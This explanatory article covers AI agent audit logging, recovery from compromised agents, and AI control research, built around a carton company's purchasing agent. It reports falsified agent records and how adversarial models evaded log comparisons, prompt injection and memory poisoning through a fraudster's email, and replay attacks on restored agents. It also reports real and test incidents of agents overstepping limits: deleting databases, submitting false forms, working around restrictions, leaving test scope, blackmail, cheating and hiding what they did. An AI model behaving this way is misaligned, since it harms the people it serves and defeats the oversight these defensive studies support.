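Most of this comes from older work, which *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) summarises. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey showed how to stop an attacker who takes over a machine from altering earlier log entries undetected. Their method can't ensure that later entries are true, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. Crosby and Wallach (2009) designed trees that give short proofs that an entry is in a log, and that a newer version of the log only extends an older one. Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for the certificates that identify websites, used Merkle logs across the internet. Its designers recognised the danger of forked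 logs but left the defence for later work. NovaFabric uses one such defence, in which independent witnesses countersign each new state of the log.

### A perfect chain can have missing entries

Hash chains and anchors protect a log's integrity (nobody has changed its entries) but don't establish its completeness (every event has an entry). If the purchasing agent pays someone through a browser and nothing records the payment, every hash in the log still matches.

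Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that sealing the log cannot close this gap. Suppose the carton company claims that a clerk approved every payment above $10,000 in March. In one possible history, the agent made two such payments, both approved. In another, it also made a third, which nobody approved and the log omitted. The log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict on both. Because the claim is true in the first history and false in the second, the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and anchors don't change this, because they cover the same two entries in both histories.

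The bank's statement would distinguish the two histories, because the bank writes it and it lists every payment from the account. A single payment on the statement with no match in a complete approval record would refute the claim. Supporting the claim takes more evidence, because the company needs an independent record that would have captured any violation.

The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate and that the audited company can't alter it. Even then, an auditor can't always tell why two records differ. In one example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, an agent's signed log contains three outgoing emails and the mail gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the agent's log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the agent had its own identity at the gateway, the auditor could rule out the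 last explanation.

### An experiment with 28 falsified records

Dai and colleagues tested this with real agent software, in an experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite. They used aider, a programming agent whose harness saves a chat history, and added a hash chain over that history. Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on 14 programming tasks, eight rebuilt from failures in production and six from a standard set of real software bugs. In 14 runs, the researchers' code stopped the harness from saving the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, with the claim that the agent had re-run the tests and all had passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain check, because the chain covered whatever the harness wrote.

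A process outside the harness kept its own ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers then compared the ledger with the harness's record, counting messages found only in the ledger as omissions and those found only in the record as fabrications. The comparison flagged all 28 falsified records.

This was an easy test, since the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules in advance, ran three harnesses with a different model, GPT-5.5, and altered copies of 66 of the resulting records. The comparison caught 64. On the 84 unaltered records, the check for fabrications raised no false alarms, and the check for omissions correctly flagged 15 as incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and asks the model to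 try again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, even though no attacker was involved.

An attacker who knows the rules can evade them more often. The researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add fabrications that would pass. None of its 65 attempts with new text passed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence did. After a one-line repair, the comparison caught all 50 attempts in a second round.

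The ledger also has to cover more than the model's messages. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model or the ledger received it, so the ledger recorded the false result. But its record of how each program exited exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for having a second record. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in a copy of each of 115 records, Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. A panel of people caught 37% of the altered copies. All of these tests used programming tasks of seven minutes or less, so the exact rates may not carry over to an office agent. The hash chain's failure does carry over, because it follows from what a hash chain covers.

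### What to record, and who should write it

The carton company could divide the record of one invoice as follows:

| What to record | Content | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The supplier's email, with its sender and hash | Mail server |
| Tool call | The call the model produced, including the account number | Payment gateway |
| Decision | The gateway's verdict and the version of the rules it used | Payment gateway |
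| Credential | Its identifier, limits and expiry, but never the secret itself | Credential service |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and exactly what the screen displayed | Approval service |
| Result | The amount, recipient and reference of the payment | Payment gateway, and separately the bank |

In a log, a tool call's arguments matter as much as the tool's name. An entry that reads "payment tool called, succeeded" would be the same for a genuine invoice and a fraudulent one. Zhao and colleagues point out this weakness in a current draft internet standard for agent identity, whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

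Records of approval need similar care. Zhao and colleagues give another example in which an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The chat entry shows only that the agent's interface recorded a click. For a payment, the approval should name the amount and account, and a component outside the agent should record it. Even a perfect record can't show what the clerk who approved the payment understood.

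Bindschaedler and colleagues would also record which versions of the software ran and, when agents delegate tasks, which agent delegated to which. They leave out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between models, providers may forbid logging it, and it is more useful for live monitoring. Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In one of their synthetic incidents, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant one. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that each entry should be written when the event happens, not reconstructed when the task ends.

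The agent must not be able to write to this log, because a compromised agent has reason to falsify it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recounts that investigators of the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident documented attempts to forge, edit or delete transcript evidence. Even an agent that can only add entries can add false ones. In the early runs by Dai and colleagues, the harness inherited the ledger's connection details and could have added entries in the outside writer's name. None of the five harnesses did, but the researchers later gave each writer a separate database account. They also confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy.

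Keeping the log on a separate machine is not enough if the agent can act without going through that machine. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an authorisation gateway on a host for which the agent has no credentials. The gateway checks each tool call it receives and adds its decision to a hash-chained log. In tests with two agent systems, Kodathala left their built-in file, web and command tools on, and the models used those tools without going through the gateway. The log would have been intact but would have had no record of those actions. A complete log therefore requires complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through the gateway, just as access control does. The carton company's payments meet this condition as long as only the payment gateway holds the bank credential.

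### What the 2026 systems prove and cost

These systems offer different guarantees, so their costs are not directly comparable:

| System | What its records can establish | What they leave open | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | Which user a call was for, and whether the gateway allowed it | Calls that bypass the gateway | At most 0.03 ms to decide on a call |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Nobody has altered, removed or reordered anchored events | Events that never reached the recorder | 48 µs per event, compared with 20 µs for a plain log |
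| NovaFabric | Nobody without the signing key has altered the record of a run | False records that a keyholder signs, and events it doesn't capture | 76 KB per run, and a slowdown too small to separate from noise |
| Dai and colleagues' ledger | Whether the harness's record omits or invents messages | A dishonest operator, unless the model's provider keeps a copy | About 1.2 ms per model call |

The provider's copies of model calls are a useful additional check on the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly.

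All of these systems are fast enough to use. The model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds each, far longer than any of the logging. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes another hash-chained log and reports that chaining took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list in memory. Even so, it reports that one processor core could record about 44,600 events a second.

Incomplete records are more of a problem, even without an attacker. An early version of NovaFabric recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals in any real run, and it reported no error. A signature on one of those records would still have verified. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the fault by comparing each record with a list of the types of event it should contain. After repairs, the records contained on average 65% of the required types. NovaFabric can't capture some types yet, and it did record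 every model call that the tests expected, so the figure doesn't mean that 35% of events were lost.

NovaFabric drops events when its local storage is full, so that logging never delays the agent. That may suit a research assistant, but the carton company's gateway should log each payment before sending the money, and refuse to pay if logging fails. An attacker could then cause a nuisance by overloading the log to stop payments, but couldn't use the overload to hide a payment.

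### Log volume and personal data

Agent Flight Recorder's entries take 512 bytes each, so 10,000 events a day would add less than 2 GB a year. Emails, attachments and the model's full context take far more space. Some harnesses also rewrite their whole record at every step. When Dai and colleagues saved each version, the copies took 7.6 times as much space as the finished records before compression, although comparing the versions required a ledger only 1.08 times the size of the finished records.

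Brömme recommends anchoring records according to the risk of the action. Routine messages can stay in local storage and share one anchor per large batch, while payments, approvals and permission changes each get their own. Ordinary code should choose between the two based on the tool involved. If the model decides which actions are important, an attacker who controls it can have a fraudulent payment classified as routine.

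Detailed logs also collect personal data, which people may have a legal right to have erased. Deleting an entry would break the chain, so designers put only a hash of the content in the chain and store the encrypted content separately. In aiAuthZ, an erasure clears the encrypted content, leaves the entry in place and adds a new entry to record the erasure. The chain can still be verified, and the company can still prove that the gateway made a decision at that point.

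Destroying the encryption key has the same effect as deleting the content if nobody can recreate the key. Agent Flight Recorder derives each event's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. Deleting only the event's key therefore achieves nothing, and the company would have to make sure that nobody could regenerate the batch key from the master secret. Hashes can leak data too. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so anyone who holds its hash can try them all. To prevent this, engineers can add a long random value to the data before hashing it, and later delete that value along with the data. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies EU data protection law. Compliance depends partly on whether the remaining entries point to a person.

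### The record-keeping duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but this duty does not apply yet. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

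The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. It is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that only pays supplier invoices is probably in neither group, but the carton company could fall into the first if it used an agent to screen job applicants.

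Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require hash chains or other cryptographic protection for logs, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues note that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A plain log kept by the harness might therefore satisfy its wording. European and international bodies are still working on technical standards for AI logging, which may require more.

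## Can an agent's actions be undone?

A good log shows the carton company what its agent did, but staff still have to repair the damage. Researchers have worked much less on repairing damage than on preventing it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature and classed only two as recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes.

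### Which actions can be reversed

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes according to what recovery would take:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example at the carton company |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Looking up an order |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | A changed delivery date in the order database |
| Compensable | A further action with an acceptable result and a known cost | An overpayment that an honest supplier refunds, less a bank fee |
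| Hard to recover | Help from a person or outside organisation, or effort that nobody can predict | A payment to a fraudster, which the bank tries to recall |
| Irreversible | Nothing would be enough | A price list emailed to a stranger |

An action is restorable only if the earlier state is fully recorded, whoever makes the repair already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A changed delivery date fails the third condition if, for example, the supplier has sent a lorry on the wrong day. Whether a payment can be recovered depends on who receives it, because an honest supplier will return the money but a fraudster may already have moved it.

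An incident in August 2026 probably failed the second condition. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The gym could presumably have corrected its own list quickly, but the agent was working for a customer.

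Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible and 31 restorable. These labels are drafts written with AI help. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI help, agreeing with 75 of the draft labels and rating 67 tools' actions as harder to undo than labelled.

Such labels didn't reduce approval requests when the researchers replayed 1,209 recorded attack-free runs, though in principle they could, since a restorable action needs less scrutiny. The researchers' system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes.

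### Snapshots and backups

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Versioned storage keeps earlier versions of each file or record, so staff can restore one record without changing the rest. Either must be in place before the harm occurs, and an "undo" command can't replace them. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a database tool made every update permanent before the tool call returned, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo.

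Restoring an old state can also destroy good work. The researchers edited a file with an agent's tool, added a later edit by another writer, and then tried to remove only the agent's change. Restoring the snapshot erased the later edit in all eight cases. They then tried a three-way merge, which compares the current file with the versions from before and just after the agent's edit. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the other in all four cases. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

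People can misjudge whether they have a backup. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to change nothing. By Lemkin's account, the agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the agent could delete both together because the hosting company, Railway, kept them on the same storage volume and let a single request erase that volume without confirmation. The agent also had an access token with broad permissions. PocketOS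 began rebuilding its records by hand. Railway later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

A backup needs its own credentials. If the carton company's agent can delete both the order database and its backup, so can anyone who controls the model. It is safer for a separate backup service to copy the database using an account that the agent's machine can't reach. That account should be able to add copies but not delete or overwrite them. Deleting a backup should require a different person's credential and a waiting period longer than the company takes to notice a problem. A 48-hour wait would be enough if staff discover the deletion the same day, but not if they discover it at the end of the month.

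The Five Eyes guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners recommends testing the procedures for recovering from a compromised agent. For the carton company, that would include occasionally restoring a backup on a spare machine. Lemkin's experience is a good reason to run this test rather than rely on what the agent says about the backup.

### Staged changes and sagas

A change is easier to cancel before it takes effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole task. File changes go into a private copy that the agent can read, while outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the task as a whole, including which data went into each message, and either releases everything it approves or discards the changes. It can't recall a message after releasing it.

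Cordon's evaluation used 45 workflows that each contained a harmful step. An unprotected agent completed all 45 harmful steps. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. It rolled back failed work in a median of about four milliseconds. But the workflows were built around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result doesn't predict how it would do against an unfamiliar attack.

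The carton company could stage its payments without any new software. If the gateway holds every payment until 17:00, staff who discover a fraud at 15:00 can cancel that day's fraudulent payments at no cost. Suppliers would wait a few more hours for their money, which hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days.

Some tasks can't wait like this, because each step has to take effect before the next can start. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, dealt with a similar problem in databases, where one long transaction could hold up many short ones. They split the long transaction into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. The database guarantees that either all of them succeed or it runs compensating transactions to amend the part that went through. If *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ are the steps, *C*₁ and *C*₂ compensate for the first two, and the third fails, the database runs

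*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁

For example, the purchasing agent might reserve $8,400 in the budget, order cartons and then try to pay a deposit. If the payment fails, the system cancels the order and then releases the reserved money. This may not fully restore the original position, because the supplier might charge a cancellation fee or have already cut the cardboard.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply these ideas to agents. In SagaLLM (2025), a language model writes the compensating actions in advance, and the system runs them in reverse order after a failure. In STRATUS, a separate undo agent lists the actions taken and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. Both approaches poorly suit a company that assumes its model is compromised. A hostile model could write a "refund" that sends more money to the fraudster, so engineers should write the compensating step for each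 tool themselves.

### Rewinding an agent can repeat its payments

Other systems let an agent go back and try again. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and working folder together at every step. A stuck agent can return to an earlier point of its choice and continue with a summary of what went wrong. GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of 82 long engineering tasks with this system and 62.2% without it. When the researchers rewound the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, which was worse than not rewinding at all.

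*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that keeps a step's results only if they pass validation, and otherwise retries. It scored 10.6% better than other leading agents. Both this study and the AgentRewind study measure recovery from honest mistakes. In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to go back and how far, so a model that serves a fraudster can leave a fraudulent payment in place. Sun and colleagues' system also relies partly on the model's own confidence to validate results.

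Rewinding also can't undo anything outside the system, and it can cause new harm. After a rewind, the agent's context no longer mentions a payment that the bank has already made, so the agent may pay again. Payment services usually prevent this with an idempotency key, a reference that the caller attaches to each request. If the same key arrives twice, the service pays only once. This works for ordinary programs, which repeat a request exactly, but a model may write a new key each time.

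*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit restoring an agent to an earlier state. A payee who controls one of the services the agent uses crashes the agent just after it has paid. The harness then restores the agent to a point before the payment, and the agent pays again. In tests with a simulated bank, the restored agent paid twice in all ten trials, while an agent that was never restored did not pay twice in any. Restoring an agent can also allow a one-time approval to be reused. An insider could use a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, rewind the agent, and use the approval again on another customer. Both attempts at this worked when the server checked only the approval's signature, but failed when it kept a list of used approvals.

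An agent can make duplicate payments even when no attacker is involved. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) let actions succeed but withheld the confirmation, as happens when a network connection drops. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks without this fault, but when it occurred in tasks they could otherwise do, they recovered correctly only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, eliminated duplicates in the wire transfer and subscription tasks, where the server supported them. However, six of the 12 services tested had no protection against duplicates. Frontier models have the same problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that they repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes on another benchmark, LIMBO.

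The carton company's gateway should therefore create the key itself from the supplier and invoice number, so the model can't change it. It should also keep the list of paid invoices somewhere a rewind won't affect.

### Undoing only what the intruder influenced

If staff find a compromise late, they face a choice between keeping the damage and losing all the work done since. In 2010 Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, described a way to avoid this on a single Linux machine. Their system, RETRO, takes periodic snapshots of the files and logs which programs read and wrote what. After an intrusion, recovery proceeds as follows:

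1. The administrator identifies the action that let the intruder in, such as a network connection.
2. RETRO restores the files that this action changed and removes the action from the history.
3. It finds later actions that used the changed files and runs them again with the corrected versions.
4. It repeats this for anything those actions influenced in turn, but skips any action whose relevant input is the same as before.

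The last step saves a lot of work. Suppose the intruder added an account to the password file, and a user called Alice then logged in. Her login read the same file but depended only on her own entry, so RETRO doesn't need to repeat it.

In tests on ten attacks, RETRO repaired six without help. In two others, the user had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two, the user had to redo some work by hand. The logging slowed programs by 35% to 127% and used 4 to 150 GB of storage a day. A conference website was at the low end of both ranges, and giving RETRO its own processor core removed the slowdown there. RETRO assumes that the intruder hasn't tampered with the logs or snapshots, and that somebody notices the intrusion before the system deletes old logs to save space. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich later extended the approach to attacks that spread between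 machines, with an early prototype described in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*.

An agent makes step 3 less predictable, because a model given the same input may produce a different tool call. The carton company could rerun ordinary calculations automatically, but have a clerk check any step that requires running the model again.

### Recovering from six bad hours

At 09:00 the carton company takes a snapshot of its order database and supplier register. At 09:10 the agent reads an email in which a fraudster claims that the carton supplier has new contact and bank details. The agent saves a note about them and requests a change to the register, which a tired clerk approves. The gateway then treats the fraudster's account as registered and pays it $8,400 and then $1,200 before a daily cap for that supplier blocks a third payment. The agent also emails the company's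 price list to the new address. At 15:10 staff notice, stop the agent and revoke its credentials.

They phone the bank first, because the chance of recalling the money falls with time. Then they can either restore the whole snapshot or trace and repair what the email influenced:

| Since 09:00 | Full rollback | Selective recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 60 deliveries that staff recorded | Lost | Kept |
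| 14 invoices that the agent matched correctly | Lost | Kept |
| Records of nine genuine payments | Lost, though the bank has sent the money | Kept |
| The carton supplier's new postal address, which a clerk entered | Lost | Kept, if staff restore only the fields that the fraud changed |
| A standing order that a clerk drafted with the fraudster's account number | Lost | Redone with the old number |
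| The fraudster's details in the register | Removed | Removed |
| Two invoices wrongly marked as paid | Unpaid again | Unpaid again |
| The agent's note about the new bank | Still there, because the snapshot didn't cover it | Withdrawn from use |
| $9,600 sent to the fraudster | Gone unless the bank recovers it | Gone unless the bank recovers it |
| The price list | Leaked | Leaked |

The full rollback loses 85 pieces of good work, while the selective recovery requires staff to redo one. The rollback could also cost more money, because nine invoices that the company has already paid would appear unpaid, and a restarted agent might pay them again. Staff would have to compare the restored database with the bank's records before they let the agent work.

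Selective recovery depends on a log that connects the email to the note, the register change and the payments. If the register's history shows only that a clerk changed an entry, somebody has to work out the connection from memory. A sensible compromise is to restore the snapshot on a separate machine and copy the old values from there instead of overwriting the live database.

The method also needs a starting point, which here is one email. But if the model had a backdoor or was misaligned, everything it had produced since the company installed it would be suspect. Staff would also have to check the 14 matched invoices, the nine payments and the work of earlier days.

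### Clearing poisoned memory

The note in the agent's memory is easy to overlook because it isn't in the order database. If it survives, the restarted agent will read that the carton supplier has changed banks and request the same register change again, perhaps from a different clerk. Restoring the memory from a backup doesn't help if the backup was made after the note.

*ElephantAgent* (2026) describes a system that keeps verified checkpoints of an agent's state. In ten trials on an ordinary harness, injected text stayed in that state every time. With the new system, all ten recoveries returned to a checkpoint from before the injection, in a median of 1.8 seconds, and the system permanently blocked anyone from resuming the poisoned version. But the clean checkpoint was at step 2 in every trial, so the test doesn't cover injected text that goes unnoticed for weeks while the agent accumulates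 useful memories.

For that situation, *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a method similar to RETRO's. Once someone identifies a faulty memory, the system traces the claims, plans and actions that drew on it. It keeps any that have independent support from a trusted source and reruns the rest. It also quarantines the faulty memory, so investigators can still read it but the agent can't retrieve it. For example, the purchasing agent might have planned to send the carton supplier's next payment on Friday. If the original order gives the same date, the plan can stay, but the account number has to come from the restored register.

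Clearing the memory still leaves the fraudster's email in the inbox, where the agent can read it again and save the same note. Files in the agent's working folder pose the same risk because ElephantAgent's checkpoints don't cover them. *Agents of Chaos* warns that poisoned material can spread when somebody copies it into another workflow. Before restarting the agent, staff should quarantine the email, search for copies of the note in shared folders and other agents' memories, and cancel any approvals that the old session obtained.

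## What does AI control research assume about the model?

Deleting the fraudster's email and the agent's saved note fixes the purchasing agent only if its model was sound to begin with. AI control research starts from the possibility that it wasn't. The field studies how to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned, and its central question is whether a deployment would stay safe if the model tried to defeat the safeguards.

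Suppose the carton company faces no fraudster, but its model has come out of training with an aim nobody intended. The model still has the purchasing agent's tools, so it might be able to send money to the wrong account, leak the price list or corrupt the supplier register before anyone stopped it. Control researchers commonly test for this by having people, or a model under instructions, play the hostile part. They then measure how much harm gets past the safeguards. If hardly any does, the company can use the model without first finding out what its aims are.

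As with "assume breach", this assumption doesn't imply that the model is probably hostile. Control research also doesn't replace alignment research, which tries to give models the right aims. Anthropic argued in September 2026 that secure infrastructure would only ever be one layer of protection, and that its Claude models should behave appropriately when the other layers fail.

In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models of that summer posed no significant "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model's autonomous actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company left out threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role, as well as milder misalignment, such as flattering users or writing code that only produces the answers a test looks for.

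### The model as an insider

An insider threat is someone with legitimate access who misuses it. The idea suits both security and AI control, because hijacked and misaligned agents both act from inside the company with valid credentials. The Five Eyes guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners applies it to an agent under an attacker's control, which could steal data or disable defences while appearing to work normally. The guidance also describes how an agent might deceive people without an attacker's involvement, for example by misrepresenting its actions to avoid being shut down or hiding a vulnerability it has found.

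The Jerusalem Post used the same comparison for tests from 2025 that involved no attacker. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or other "insider-style misconduct" in up to 96% of scenarios, most often when it faced replacement or conflicting goals. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, so that figure is weak evidence about current models. Its later case studies cover less dramatic behaviour in simulated workplaces, such as altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. A purchasing agent would have more opportunity for these than for blackmail.

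A careful company doesn't let one clerk both register a supplier and pay it, however honest the clerk seems, and it doesn't let clerks audit themselves. Security engineers and control researchers would both apply the same rules to a model.

But the clerk could lose a job or go to prison, which deters some dishonesty, and it isn't clear that anything deters a model in the same way. A model is easier to investigate than the clerk, however, because its developer can return it to the moment before a harmful act, change one piece of evidence and see whether it acts differently.

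### How the two adversaries differ

Engineers who assume a breach usually have an outside attacker in mind, even when their safeguards would also stop a misaligned model. Control researchers have the model in mind, which changes several other assumptions:

| | Assume-breach security | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary? | A person outside, who works through the model | The model itself |
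| What does it know? | Whatever that person can find out or guess | Whatever is in the model's context and training, possibly including how the safeguards work |
| How long does it persist? | Until staff remove the hostile text from the agent's context, memory and files | Until somebody retrains or replaces the model |
| Do all copies share the fault? | Only those that read the text | Potentially all that run on the same weights (learned parameters) |
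| What counts as success? | No prohibited action takes effect | No unacceptable harm occurs, even through permitted actions |

Control researchers tend to assume that the adversary knows how the safeguards work, apart from secrets such as keys that it never sees. A fraudster has to guess that the carton company sends payments above $10,000 to a clerk, but the model may have read the rule in its instructions or worked it out from earlier refusals. However, the fraudster can be sure that the company is real, while the model has only its inputs to go on and may not be able to tell real work from a test. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, so a model could pass the company's trials and still misbehave afterwards.

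A misaligned model can also wait, perhaps processing invoices correctly for a year before it misbehaves. Waiting is harder if the agent keeps no memory between sessions, because each new session would have to arrive at the same plan independently or find notes an earlier session left.

Copies of a model with the same weights don't necessarily act alike. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, measuring how often agents cheated to pass an automated check after seeing others do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating spread without anyone writing a prompt injection, and it carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with no record of teammates' submissions, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted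 cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A fault in the weights may therefore stay hidden in most copies until something in their context brings it out.

The two fields also interpret a blocked action differently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't count a prohibited action as a security violation if the system stops it in time. Control researchers would agree that no harm was done, but they would also treat the attempt as evidence about the model. Suppose the payment gateway refuses an account number that the agent submitted. If the number appears in a supplier's email, staff can quarantine the email and carry on. If it appears in nothing the agent read, they have reason to suspect the model, including every other copy the company runs.

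Some sabotage would never trigger a refusal. A misaligned model might resolve every doubtful delivery record in one supplier's favour, so the company overpays by small amounts for months. Each payment would go to a registered account and match an order. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* covers only the enforcement of policies on actions and leaves deceptive behaviour within the model to others. Control research has to count this loss as a failure, which makes its standard harder to meet and to measure.

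### Unintended actions on real websites

Models already do things their users didn't want, without any attacker. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of incident. Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have;
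- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The link-shortening cases involved a hole like the one Ayush Paul found in Claude's fetching tool, but Paul set out to defeat the tool's limits, while Claude did so in the course of its work. If a payment was refused, a persistent purchasing agent might look for another way to pay, even though the supplier was honest and the manager only wanted the invoice settled.

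Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form saying that it might have information about one of them. The false tip served no obvious hidden aim. The model had an open-ended task and a live form, and nothing stopped it from submitting it.

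Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. It thought clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But it noted that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so better wording can't fully solve the problem.

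More serious actions occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21%), it went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate comes from a hacking exercise, so it can't be applied to invoices, but the test does show that one model given the same challenge went out of bounds in some runs and not in others.

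### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Seven of the results show the range:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
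| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the software that scores the task, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The purchasing model that splits a $15,000 invoice to avoid human approval would be cheating in much the same way.

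The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough to matter when a company chooses a model. The three Google models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer's name is a poor guide to a model's rate. The exact rates depend on the scenarios, and an agent that matches invoices will have different incentives to misbehave.

Cheating is also easy to miss. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute didn't prompt any model to cheat. It used another model as a monitor to read each run's full reasoning and actions, and checked the monitor against examples people had found by hand. The institute treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

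### Why cheating doesn't establish a hostile aim

By a broad definition, an agent that cheats on a task is misaligned, since its user wanted the task done properly. Control research usually assumes a worse adversary, one that keeps the same aim from one task to the next and chooses when to act on it.

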